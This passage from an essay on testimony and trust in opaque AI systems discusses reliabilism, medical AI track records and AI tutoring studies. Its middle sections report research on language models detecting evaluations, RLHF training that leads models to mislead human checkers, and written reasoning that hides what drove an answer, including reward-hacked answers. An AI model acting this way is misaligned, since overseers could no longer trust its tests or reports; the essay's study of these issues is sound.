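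The transplant patient lacked the same abilities when she gave up juice on the pharmacist's word alone, and nobody thinks less of her for it. Her kidney is just as safe whatever her reasons. We judge people's moral conduct partly by their reasons, so a correct verdict helps Eleanor less than it helps the patient. People may feel similarly about philosophy, where few would accept a conclusion merely because a good philosopher holds it. Gaultier (2025), in *The Puzzle of Philosophical Testimony and the Place of Understanding in Philosophy*, attributes our reaction to philosophical testimony to the central place of understanding in philosophy.

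Sliwa defends moral testimony on the grounds that people often have good reason to ask a friend's advice, for example when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgment. Someone who asks because she wants to treat others fairly, and then follows the advice, is hardly acting from a bad motive. This is a good defence of asking for advice, and of acting on it when there is no time to think, but Eleanor would still be unable to say anything about fish.

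Boyd, in a later article, *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* (2020), argues that the trouble comes from deference and not from testimony in general. He thinks a hearer can gain moral understanding from testimony that is cooperative. For example, Eleanor's friend might describe what happens on factory farms and say why she thinks it matters, and Eleanor might object that some farms are better than others. By the end, Eleanor could have her own reasons for giving up meat, though she would not have found them without her friend.

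This works well if she takes a fact about farms on trust. It is less clear what happens if she also takes a moral premise on trust. Suppose she accepts on her friend's word that the suffering of animals matters, but is indifferent to the thought of a hen in pain. She could still have all six abilities on Hills's list. If someone told her that fish feel pain, she would conclude that eating them is probably wrong too, and she could explain why. Yet she seems to lack much of what Hills wanted her to have, so the six abilities may not be enough in morality. Grimm suggests that a hearer may need certain responses of will and feeling before she can take in a moral explanation. If so, the friend might get further by asking Eleanor whether she would let anyone keep her dog in a cage that size.

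## Judging opaque machines by their track record

Eleanor could ask her friend for reasons, and the transplant patient could ask her pharmacist. People now put similar questions to computer programs, and often nobody, not even the engineers who built the program, can follow how it reached its answer. Before asking whether such a program can help anyone understand something, we need to know whether people are justified in believing its answers.

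Suppose the patient's clinic offers a program for questions about food and medicines. She asks whether she can eat pomelo while taking cyclosporine and gets the answer that she should avoid it. The advice is sound, but neither she nor the clinic's staff can trace how the program produced it.

### Opacity and reliability

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, defined epistemic opacity while writing about computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything in it that bears on whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature as a human being makes it impossible for her to know all this.

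*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) treats the relevant parts of the process as steps in an argument for its result. A person may be unable to get at the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them after using them, or she may have them all but lack the time to check them. A programmer who knows every circuit in a processor can justify each step by which a short program prints "hello world", so the process is not opaque to her. A large simulation has far too many steps for this. The patient faces similar limits with her pharmacist, but a pharmacologist could check the pharmacist's grounds for her. No human expert can do this for a process that is essentially opaque to human beings.

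If people had to check every step before believing a result, scientists could not justifiably believe most of what their computers calculate. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a view they call computational reliabilism, which adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On their view, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, describes the view as an attempt to answer or bypass the problem of opacity. It bypasses the problem, since the process stays as opaque as before.

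On Goldman's theory alone, someone could be justified in believing a reliable machine she knew nothing about. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking the machine reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly, that its results match measurements, that differently built models give the same result, and that similar methods have worked before. They can also consult experts, though Durán and Formanek count expert opinion as weak support on its own. Each of these checks needs support itself, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of support ends. Hume was in a similar position, since he did not think any argument could prove that reports would go on matching the facts.

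### Faces, cancer and radiation

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and says that reliability is more than a track record. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to pick out criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given one random photograph from each group, it would rate the convicted or wanted person as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán mistakenly takes the score to mean that the network sorted about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the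 two sets of photographs.

Durán denies that this entitles anyone to believe that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with any accepted theory of crime. He therefore wants evidence, besides technical performance, that the program fits established scientific knowledge and that researchers have debated and retested it.

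A follower of Hume could reach much the same verdict by asking which cases the record covered. It covered these photographs, and people may wear a different expression when the police take their picture. About four in ten of the photographs showed a wanted or convicted person. The proportion in an ordinary street is far lower, so most of the people the network picked out there would probably be innocent. Scientific knowledge still matters on this view, because it helps us judge which new cases are like the old ones.

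Durán's other examples also depend on that judgment. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, based on its reported success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. The local doctors might have been wrong, but a Danish hospital could not simply rely on the American record. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its makers had reused software from an earlier machine, where it had a good record partly because hardware locks stopped the same kind of fault from hurting anyone.

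### Does it matter that nobody can explain it?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on many treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. London concludes that testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. He calls a blanket preference for simpler programs "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

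London also insists that doctors should use a program only for the task it has been tested on. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who read the low score as a reason to send them home would have endangered them. So a program's good record at predicting what happens under present treatment is no evidence that doctors can use it to choose treatments.

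Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that accurate programs do not automatically make patients healthier. Doctors have to act on the output, and they are more likely to reject advice from a program that seems opaque, even when following it would give better results. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. An opaque program is right 95% of the time but they follow it in only half of cases, while a simpler one is right 90% of the time and they follow it in nine cases out of ten. If they are equally likely to follow a program whether it is right or wrong, they will be right 87.5% of the time with the opaque program and 89% with the simpler one.

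This is a good argument about which program a hospital should buy, but it does not show that the opaque program's answers deserve less belief, since in this example they are right more often. The two sides are closer than they sound, because London wants hospitals to test a program's effect on patients in trials before adopting it. Hatherley and colleagues add that the choice may sometimes be unnecessary, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that models people can follow often perform as well as opaque ones, especially on well-organized data.

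### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose the clinic's pharmacologists pick 300 of the program's answers at random, compare each with published trials and find no mistakes. If the program got one answer in a hundred wrong, its chance of getting all 300 right would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A program with a higher error rate would be even less likely to pass. So either the error rate is below about 1%, or the pharmacologists have seen something that had less than one chance in twenty of happening. Statisticians say that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. When nobody finds any errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers checked, so 3,000 correct answers would lower it to 0.1%. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

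The 95% describes how often the method would mislead us. To work out how probable it is that this program is good, we also need to know how probable that was before the test. If we assume beforehand that every possible error rate is equally likely, as in the calculation Price took from Bayes, the probability that the rate is below 1% is also about 95%. A clinic that has seen several similar programs fail should put that probability lower.

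The calculation treats each answer as a separate trial. But suppose the 300 questions come in 30 groups of ten, each group about one drug, and the program gets each group either all right or all wrong. Then the pharmacologists have made only 30 separate trials, and the limit rises to nearly 10%.

A program's track record also applies only while the program stays the same. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses systems that developers keep updating and what users should do when their own judgment conflicts with the machine's. Computational reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable, but the paper finds this insufficient at present. One difficulty is that a doctor would need to know her own track record on such cases, and few doctors do.

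An error rate just under 1% may still be too high. A program that answered a million questions could give nearly 10,000 wrong answers, and some of these could cause a patient to lose a kidney. Humphreys objected to reliabilism on the grounds that an error can be dreadful even when it is too rare to affect the statistics, as when a program that is nearly always right about suspects identifies an innocent person. Smart, James and colleagues argue that reliability cannot morally justify using a machine in such cases, and they want sound human procedures around it. These objections mostly concern how to act on an answer. The clinic can believe that 99% of the program's answers are right and still ask a pharmacist to confirm any answer that tells a patient something is safe.

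### Answers that nobody can check

The pharmacologists could check an answer only if somebody had published a trial of the combination. But a patient who asks about a well-studied combination could have read the answer in a leaflet. She needs the program most when nobody has studied her combination, and none of the 300 answers were about unstudied combinations.

Suppose that nine questions in ten have published answers, and that the program gets 1% of these wrong and 30% of the others. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, but checks against published trials would show only the 1% rate, however many we made. The two rates could easily differ this much. If the program was trained on the published trials, it might repeat their results without being able to predict new ones.

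Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who consults a language model, a program trained to continue text, about a puzzling patient. The model has scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but it might have used shortcuts that will fail on this patient. The doctor could look for the model's record on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on the cause of the disease, which is what she wants to learn from the model.

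Human experts also give advice that nobody can check, but we know more about how far their track records extend. A pharmacist who can explain why grapefruit juice is dangerous will probably also give sensible advice about a drip. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people's abilities go together often enough to support such inferences, whereas a language model's answers come from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel, so it may do well at one task and badly at a similar one. They therefore want to look inside the model to see whether a sound mechanism controls the answer. This could help to show which new cases the track record covers, though it would not replace the record.

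The clinic can also narrow the gap from outside the program by saving its answers about untested combinations, waiting for new trials and comparing the results, much as someone might test an astronomer by waiting for a predicted eclipse. Researchers tend to run trials on combinations they suspect, so the tested combinations would not be a random sample of what patients ask about, but the program could not have learned the results beforehand.

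### Tests and approval

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. An inspector could have repeated the official test 300 times and recorded a pass each time.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect tests, but a language model may become able to do so without anyone intending it. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The study didn't measure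 whether models behave differently when they detect a test, but if they can detect one, a tester has to rule that possibility out. The simplest way is to check answers the program has already given to real patients, because those answers were produced in ordinary use.

Errors by the checkers are harder to rule out. Many developers train language models by asking people which of several answers is better, then adjusting the model to give more answers of the kind people preferred. A wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people who had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Some answers concerned a long passage of text, and others were computer programs. After this training, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share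 of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

A track record is only as reliable as the checking behind it. If the clinic's checkers missed six in ten errors, a clean run of 300 would put the error rate below about 2.5% instead of 1%. The pharmacologists avoid much of this problem by comparing answers with published trials instead of judging whether they sound right.

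### Hume's questions for a witness

Hume judged witnesses partly by their number, agreement, interest and manner, and each test needs some adjustment for machines.

A patient who doubts one program might ask another and feel reassured if the two agree. Locke had warned that authors who copy one source add nothing to it, and language models learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to err together when they shared neither.

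An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose two programs each get 100 questions in 1,000 wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent and evenly spread, they will agree on the right answer 810 times and on a wrong one about 3 times, so a patient who trusts them when they agree will be misled about once in 240 times. Now suppose instead that both are wrong on the same 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 36 of them. They will agree on the right answer 860 times, and she will be misled about once in 25 times. That is still better than trusting one program, which is wrong once in ten times. But a clinic that used one language model to check another would miss many of the errors.

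A language model does not profit from a false answer about pomelo. But training it on people's approval can still distort its answers, much as self-interest distorts a human witness's testimony, because the training favours answers that please the listener. The company that runs the model may also have an interest in what it says, for example if the company sells advertising to juice makers.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which people took fluent, confident wording as a sign that an answer was credible, even when the wording had nothing to do with accuracy. Hume would still have taken manner into account, because he thought we learn from experience how much weight to give a speaker's hesitation. We can learn the same about programs. Suppose each of two programs gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong. The first sounds equally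 sure of everything. The second marks 100 answers as doubtful, and 40 of its 50 errors are among them. The remaining 900 answers contain only 10 errors, so a patient who asks her pharmacist about the doubtful ones is much safer with the second program, although both have the same track record. Karnatak and colleagues make a related demand, that a program should show its limits when the user is deciding whether to rely on it.

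### Asking the machine for its reasons

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reader may hope to judge the answer by it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

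In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to give the rewarded answer more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. The models dated from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones. The hints were also simple, and on harder problems a model might need to use the steps it writes down.

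Arithmetic shows more clearly how a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as schoolbooks teach. Hatherley and colleagues quote a study which found that people, too, are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

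The schoolbook account is still a correct proof that the sum is 95, and a reader can check it herself. So an untrue account of how a machine got its answer may contain a good argument for the answer. But it cannot reassure her about the next answer, because the machine may not use that method at all. A separate program that explains the machine's decisions does not remove this doubt. Hatherley and colleagues point out that such explanations only approximate what the machine does, so the user also has to ask how reliable the explanations are.

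### Is there anyone speaking?

This treats the program as a kind of witness, and many philosophers would object. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that on most accounts a person testifies only if she intends to communicate something, and that present AI systems probably intend nothing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model forms no beliefs about the world. It repeatedly picks a likely next word, and produces true and false sentences in the same way. They worry that readers come to feel that they know something when no one has judged whether it is true.

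The program's answer about pomelo counts as testimony on the broad definition, but there may be no speaker whom the patient could trust, resent or blame. This matters to the assurance view, because a program without intentions cannot guarantee anything. But the customer who overheard the pharmacist also managed without a guarantee.

A machine's answers can also be reliable even if it has no beliefs, as a thermometer's readings are. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set the question of belief aside for a similar reason in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper written at Google. They say that what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people and the information people share.

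Some philosophers respond by changing the concepts. Ori Freiman speaks of "AI-testimony", and Rico Hauswald revises the concept of epistemic authority so that machines can qualify. Bell thinks that new definitions do little to help us decide when to rely on a machine. He proposes treating the machine as if it were a human testifier while keeping track of where the comparison fails, much as scientists reason from a model that resembles its subject only in some respects.

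Judging by track record suits the inductive account, because a hearer can count a machine's errors as she would a neighbour's. But her reason for expecting the neighbour's record to hold does not carry over to the machine. Hume could point to the shame people feel when caught lying, and a man who cares about his reputation will probably be truthful on new subjects too. We cannot assume that anything in a language model has the same effect as shame, so we have to test it further, or study its workings, to find out how far its record is a guide to new subjects.

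### What becomes of Reid's default

Bell asks whether the old dispute about reductionism returns for machines. Reid's position is harder to apply to them than Hume's. Reid described a natural tendency to believe what others tell us and a matching tendency to tell the truth. Fluent text can trigger our tendency to believe, whatever produced it, but whether a machine has anything like the tendency to tell the truth depends on how its makers built it.

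A defender of Reid might answer that language models inherit truthfulness from us, since they learn from what people have written, and people mostly write what they believe. This may be partly right, but people also write novels and advertisements, and a program can combine phrases from true sentences into a false one. To find out how much of our truthfulness carries over, somebody has to check the answers, which is how Hume thought we should judge testimony.

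Burge's version of the default, which treats an intelligible statement as a sign of a rational source, has a similar problem. Developers train language models to produce intelligible text, and the models do so whether they are right or wrong. The intelligibility of a model's text is therefore weaker evidence than Burge needed.

The default-trust account is compatible with all this, because anyone who has heard that these programs sometimes invent things has a reason to doubt them. A program's good track record on similar questions can overcome that doubt. On Reid's account, a newcomer who has heard nothing either way could still be excused for believing the program as she would a stranger, but her not having been warned doesn't make the program more reliable.

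Default trust may still apply to the people around the machine. If the pharmacist reads the program's answer about pomelo, checks it against the trials and passes it on, the patient is trusting him, as she did about grapefruit. If he forwards the answer without reading it, he gives her no reason to believe it beyond the program's record, though she may well think he does.

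## What people learn from systems they cannot inspect

Suppose the clinic's program is right about pomelo, and its record gives the patient good reason to believe it. She has a correct verdict but can't explain it. A program nobody can follow may seem obviously unable to help anyone understand anything, since people would be using something they don't understand to try to understand the world.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan distinguishes understanding how a model works from using it to understand its subject. She argues that opacity stops people from understanding the model, but that the main obstacle to understanding the world is weak evidence connecting the model to it.

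### Coins, moles and faces

Her first example is a model that anyone can run by hand. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether people's individual preferences alone, without racist institutions, could segregate a neighbourhood. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. When no coin had to move any more, the two kinds were in separate areas.

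Someone can learn from Schelling's model without following each coin or knowing whether he used a board or a computer. But the model shows only how segregation could arise. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers need evidence that its residents moved for the reason the model assumes. They found some evidence of this only many years later, and it was limited. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

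She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. The network may therefore have been tracking doctors' decisions as well as diseases. Deep Patient shows that a single model can predict many illnesses, but it doesn't explain why anyone falls ill.

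Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang built the third network, which judged sexual orientation from faces on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time, and for women the figure was 83%. Kosinski and Wang took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. So Sullivan thinks the network gives no understanding of why people's orientations differ.

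### What the comparison leaves out

The three networks are equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain why some help us understand more than others. For the same reason, comparing them cannot show that opacity is harmless. To test that, we would need two models supported by equally good evidence, one opaque and one not.

Schelling's board comes closer to such a test, but it hides only details that don't matter, such as the path of a single coin. Everyone can see the preference for similar neighbours, which explains the segregation. A doctor who uses the melanoma network knows how engineers trained it. She can also look at a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that most affected the result. These maps can expose a bad model, such as one that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But she cannot tell from a bright patch over a mole whether the network responded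 to the mole's colour, its edge or something no dermatologist has noticed. So most of what she understands about the mole comes from dermatology.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes Boge's distinction between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. A doctor doesn't need to know how a network learns, but if it has found a new sign of cancer, somebody has to work out what the sign is before anyone can investigate it. The paper also discusses Meskhidze's argument that cosmologists gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside conventional simulations. That may well be true, but the understanding rests on the simulations, which are not opaque.

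Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison of neural networks with simple models like Schelling's. She considers the networks instead as phenomenological models, which describe how observations go together without representing what produces them. For example, a tide table drawn up from old harbour records can predict tomorrow's high water without representing the moon's pull. If neural networks are like the table, then better evidence makes their predictions safer to rely on but does not turn them into explanations.

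Sullivan is right that an opaque model can contribute to understanding, but much depends on who is using it. If a program flags a fruit that nobody has studied and gives no reason, a pharmacologist who knows about the intestinal enzyme can guess which chemicals to look for and test her guess. The patient, who has never heard of those chemicals, can only stop eating the fruit.

Unlike these networks, a language model can write an explanation as well as give a verdict, but its inner workings are just as opaque. Researchers have therefore begun to test what people can do after using one.

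### Pupils who asked for the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes the best-known experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

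The classes differed only in the help they had while practising. Some used their notes and textbook. Others also had a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third set had a tutor built on the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Help during practice | Average practice score (out of 100) | Average exam score (out of 100) |
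|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

The scores for the two programs are the textbook group's averages plus the effects that Bastani and colleagues estimated. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Both programs used the same model, so its opacity cannot explain why the pupils did worse with one program than with the other.

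The chatbot's mistakes affected pupils' practice, but there is little evidence that it harmed pupils by teaching them those mistakes. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems it always got right, its users scored about 36 points higher than the textbook group, but this advantage vanished on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. If the pupils had learned these errors, they should also have done especially badly on the matching exam problems. There was no clear sign of that for errors of reasoning, and only weak signs for errors of arithmetic.

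Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main trouble was that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" A pupil who copies a correct answer gets the practice problem right without doing the work that would prepare her for the next one.

The exam tested more than memory, because the numbers and wording had changed. In Hills's terms, pupils had to apply what they had learned to a similar case. But they didn't have to explain why a method works or notice when it would fail, so their scores don't show whether they understood the method or had only drilled it.

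In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. They then tested whether the programmers understood the library's concepts, could read code that used it and could find faults in such code. Those with the assistant did worse. Among them, people who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to learn more than those who had the assistant write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

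*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, another paper from 2026, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the effort of learning. FutureEd notes that it is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

### Hints and practice

The tutor in the Turkish experiment avoided the harm done by the plain chatbot, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook. Allowing for chance, the difference could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. This is surprising because the tutor's users had scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice. They could evidently solve many problems with a hint that they could not solve alone an hour later. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement over the chatbot came from the hints.

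An experiment at Harvard had much more favourable results. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with classes in which students solve problems together before the teacher explains them. For one week, some of the 194 physics undergraduates studied with the tutor while the others went to class, and the next week they swapped. The topics were surface tension and fluid flow. All the students took a test before and after each lesson.

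The students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, the researchers' 2024 preprint, reported that they learned more than twice as much. Here too the program did more than answer questions. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, Kestin gave the program the same activities and feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

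These results do not contradict the Turkish ones. The Harvard study compared the tutor with a class, where everyone moves at roughly the same pace, and its students were new to the topic. The Turkish study compared the tutor with practising from a book, and its pupils were reviewing what their teacher had just explained. A tutor may be better than a class at introducing a subject without being better than a textbook for practice.

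The Harvard test is also weak evidence of how deeply the students learned, because a student can gain a lot on a first test by picking up the basic ideas and terms. The researchers themselves claim the advantage for a first substantial introduction to difficult material. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) quotes their hope that such tutors will free class time for advanced problem-solving. To find out whether the tutor's students understood fluids better, it would help to ask them a month later how water will flow through an unfamiliar pipe.

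### Explanations and summaries

People can also read an explanation without any coaching. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems from four subject areas. Some could read help written by ChatGPT, some could read help written by human tutors, and some had no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with no help. Only ChatGPT's help produced a significantly larger gain than no help, but its lead over the human tutors' help was small enough to be due to chance.

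So people can learn from a machine's explanation even though they can't see how the machine produced it, much as Lilith's pupils learned from a teacher who did not believe her own lesson. The help in this experiment was a fixed text tied to each problem. The plain chatbot in the Turkish school could also have explained its answers, but most pupils seem not to have wanted explanations.

Outside mathematics, people often use a chatbot to learn about a topic in general. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a practical topic, such as growing vegetables, from a chatbot's summary or ordinary web search, and then wrote advice for someone else. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, says participants could search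 or question the chatbot for as long as they liked.

People who had learned about a topic from the chatbot wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

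Melumad and Yun found a difference even when the core facts were the same, so the extra information that searchers came across is probably not the whole explanation. They think that people who read separate web pages have to compare and combine them, whereas people who read a summary find this already done for them. Similarly, Grimm's dinner guest would rather have a whole corkscrew than a set of parts, but someone who wants to know how a corkscrew works might learn more from the parts.

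Hills's list of abilities includes explaining something in one's own words, so advice is a better sign of understanding than a multiple-choice test would be. It is still imperfect, because a gardener can write three detailed pages about when to water tomatoes without knowing why they need it. The chatbot users also put less effort into writing, and someone may understand more than she bothers to write down. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with their own gardens might have read the same summary more carefully or clicked through to its sources.

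### Teaching chess without words

In all these experiments, the machine passed on things that people already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people something that only a machine had discovered. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player, but it cannot explain its moves.

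The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns, which they called concepts, that distinguished the lines of play it selected from those it rejected. They discarded any concepts that appeared in human games, and any they could not teach to another chess network through examples. For each remaining concept, they collected positions that illustrated it, together with AlphaZero's solutions.

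Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some chess positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, although nobody had explained the concepts to them in words.

In the version published in 2025, Schut and colleagues call the human study small and preliminary. They compared each player's score with that player's earlier score, not with the scores of players who had practised on the same positions without seeing the solutions. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle, or from learning that AlphaZero tends to choose surprising moves.

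If the improvement is real, the grandmasters learned something they could apply to similar positions, which a list of correct moves would not have given them. They may still have been unable to say why the moves were good, since strong players often choose a move because it looks right and find the reasons later. Researchers could test for understanding by asking them to explain the idea behind a move and then say which small change to the position would make it fail.

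Schut and colleagues found the concepts by making what AlphaZero had learned less opaque, but the grandmasters never saw its internal activity and did not need to. The link between the model and its subject was also very strong, because AlphaZero's subject is chess and a good player can test a move by analysing what follows. The grandmasters also brought decades of experience to the puzzles. A beginner who studied the same solutions would probably have learned only the moves.

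### Averages

Several reviews that pool many smaller trials look better for AI, on average, than the Turkish experiment does. *The calculator analogy* (2026) summarizes four large reviews from 2025, all of which found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge.

The reviews combine such different studies that their averages are hard to apply to a new case. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) combined 12 trials in which 955 students used language models as personal study aids. Their average advantage on tests of theoretical knowledge was 0.53 standard deviations, which would put a typical student with the aid above about 70% of students without it. But the predicted range for the result of a further trial runs from −0.81 to 1.88, or from serious harm to a very large benefit. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence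 as very low.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) tried to explain the variation by sorting the trials according to what students did or how researchers tested them. It found no significant differences between types of task or types of test. The task and the test may still matter, because a broad category like "problem resolution" could include both the plain chatbot and the tutor from the Turkish school, which had very different effects on the exam.

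### Feeling that one understands

People may also be wrong about how much they have understood. In 2016 the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a kind of rock that glows. Some people read that scientists could fully explain the phenomenon, and others read that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither group read an explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when people read that the scientists' explanation was secret, so it seems to depend on having access to those who know.

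Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied this work to science in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They warned that researchers who rely on AI tools may think they understand more than they do. Researchers may also think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those the tools can test, and may wrongly assume that the tools offer a neutral point of view. Messeri and Crockett did not test their argument on scientists. Wang and Kosinski's claim about hormones is an example of the kind of error they described, because Wang and Kosinski mistook success in predicting people's orientation for insight into its cause.

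Later experiments on students partly support the worry. In the Turkish school, pupils with the plain chatbot learned less than the others but did not think they had, and pupils with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* mentions another study, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged with the material but scored lower on a test than students who studied in traditional ways.

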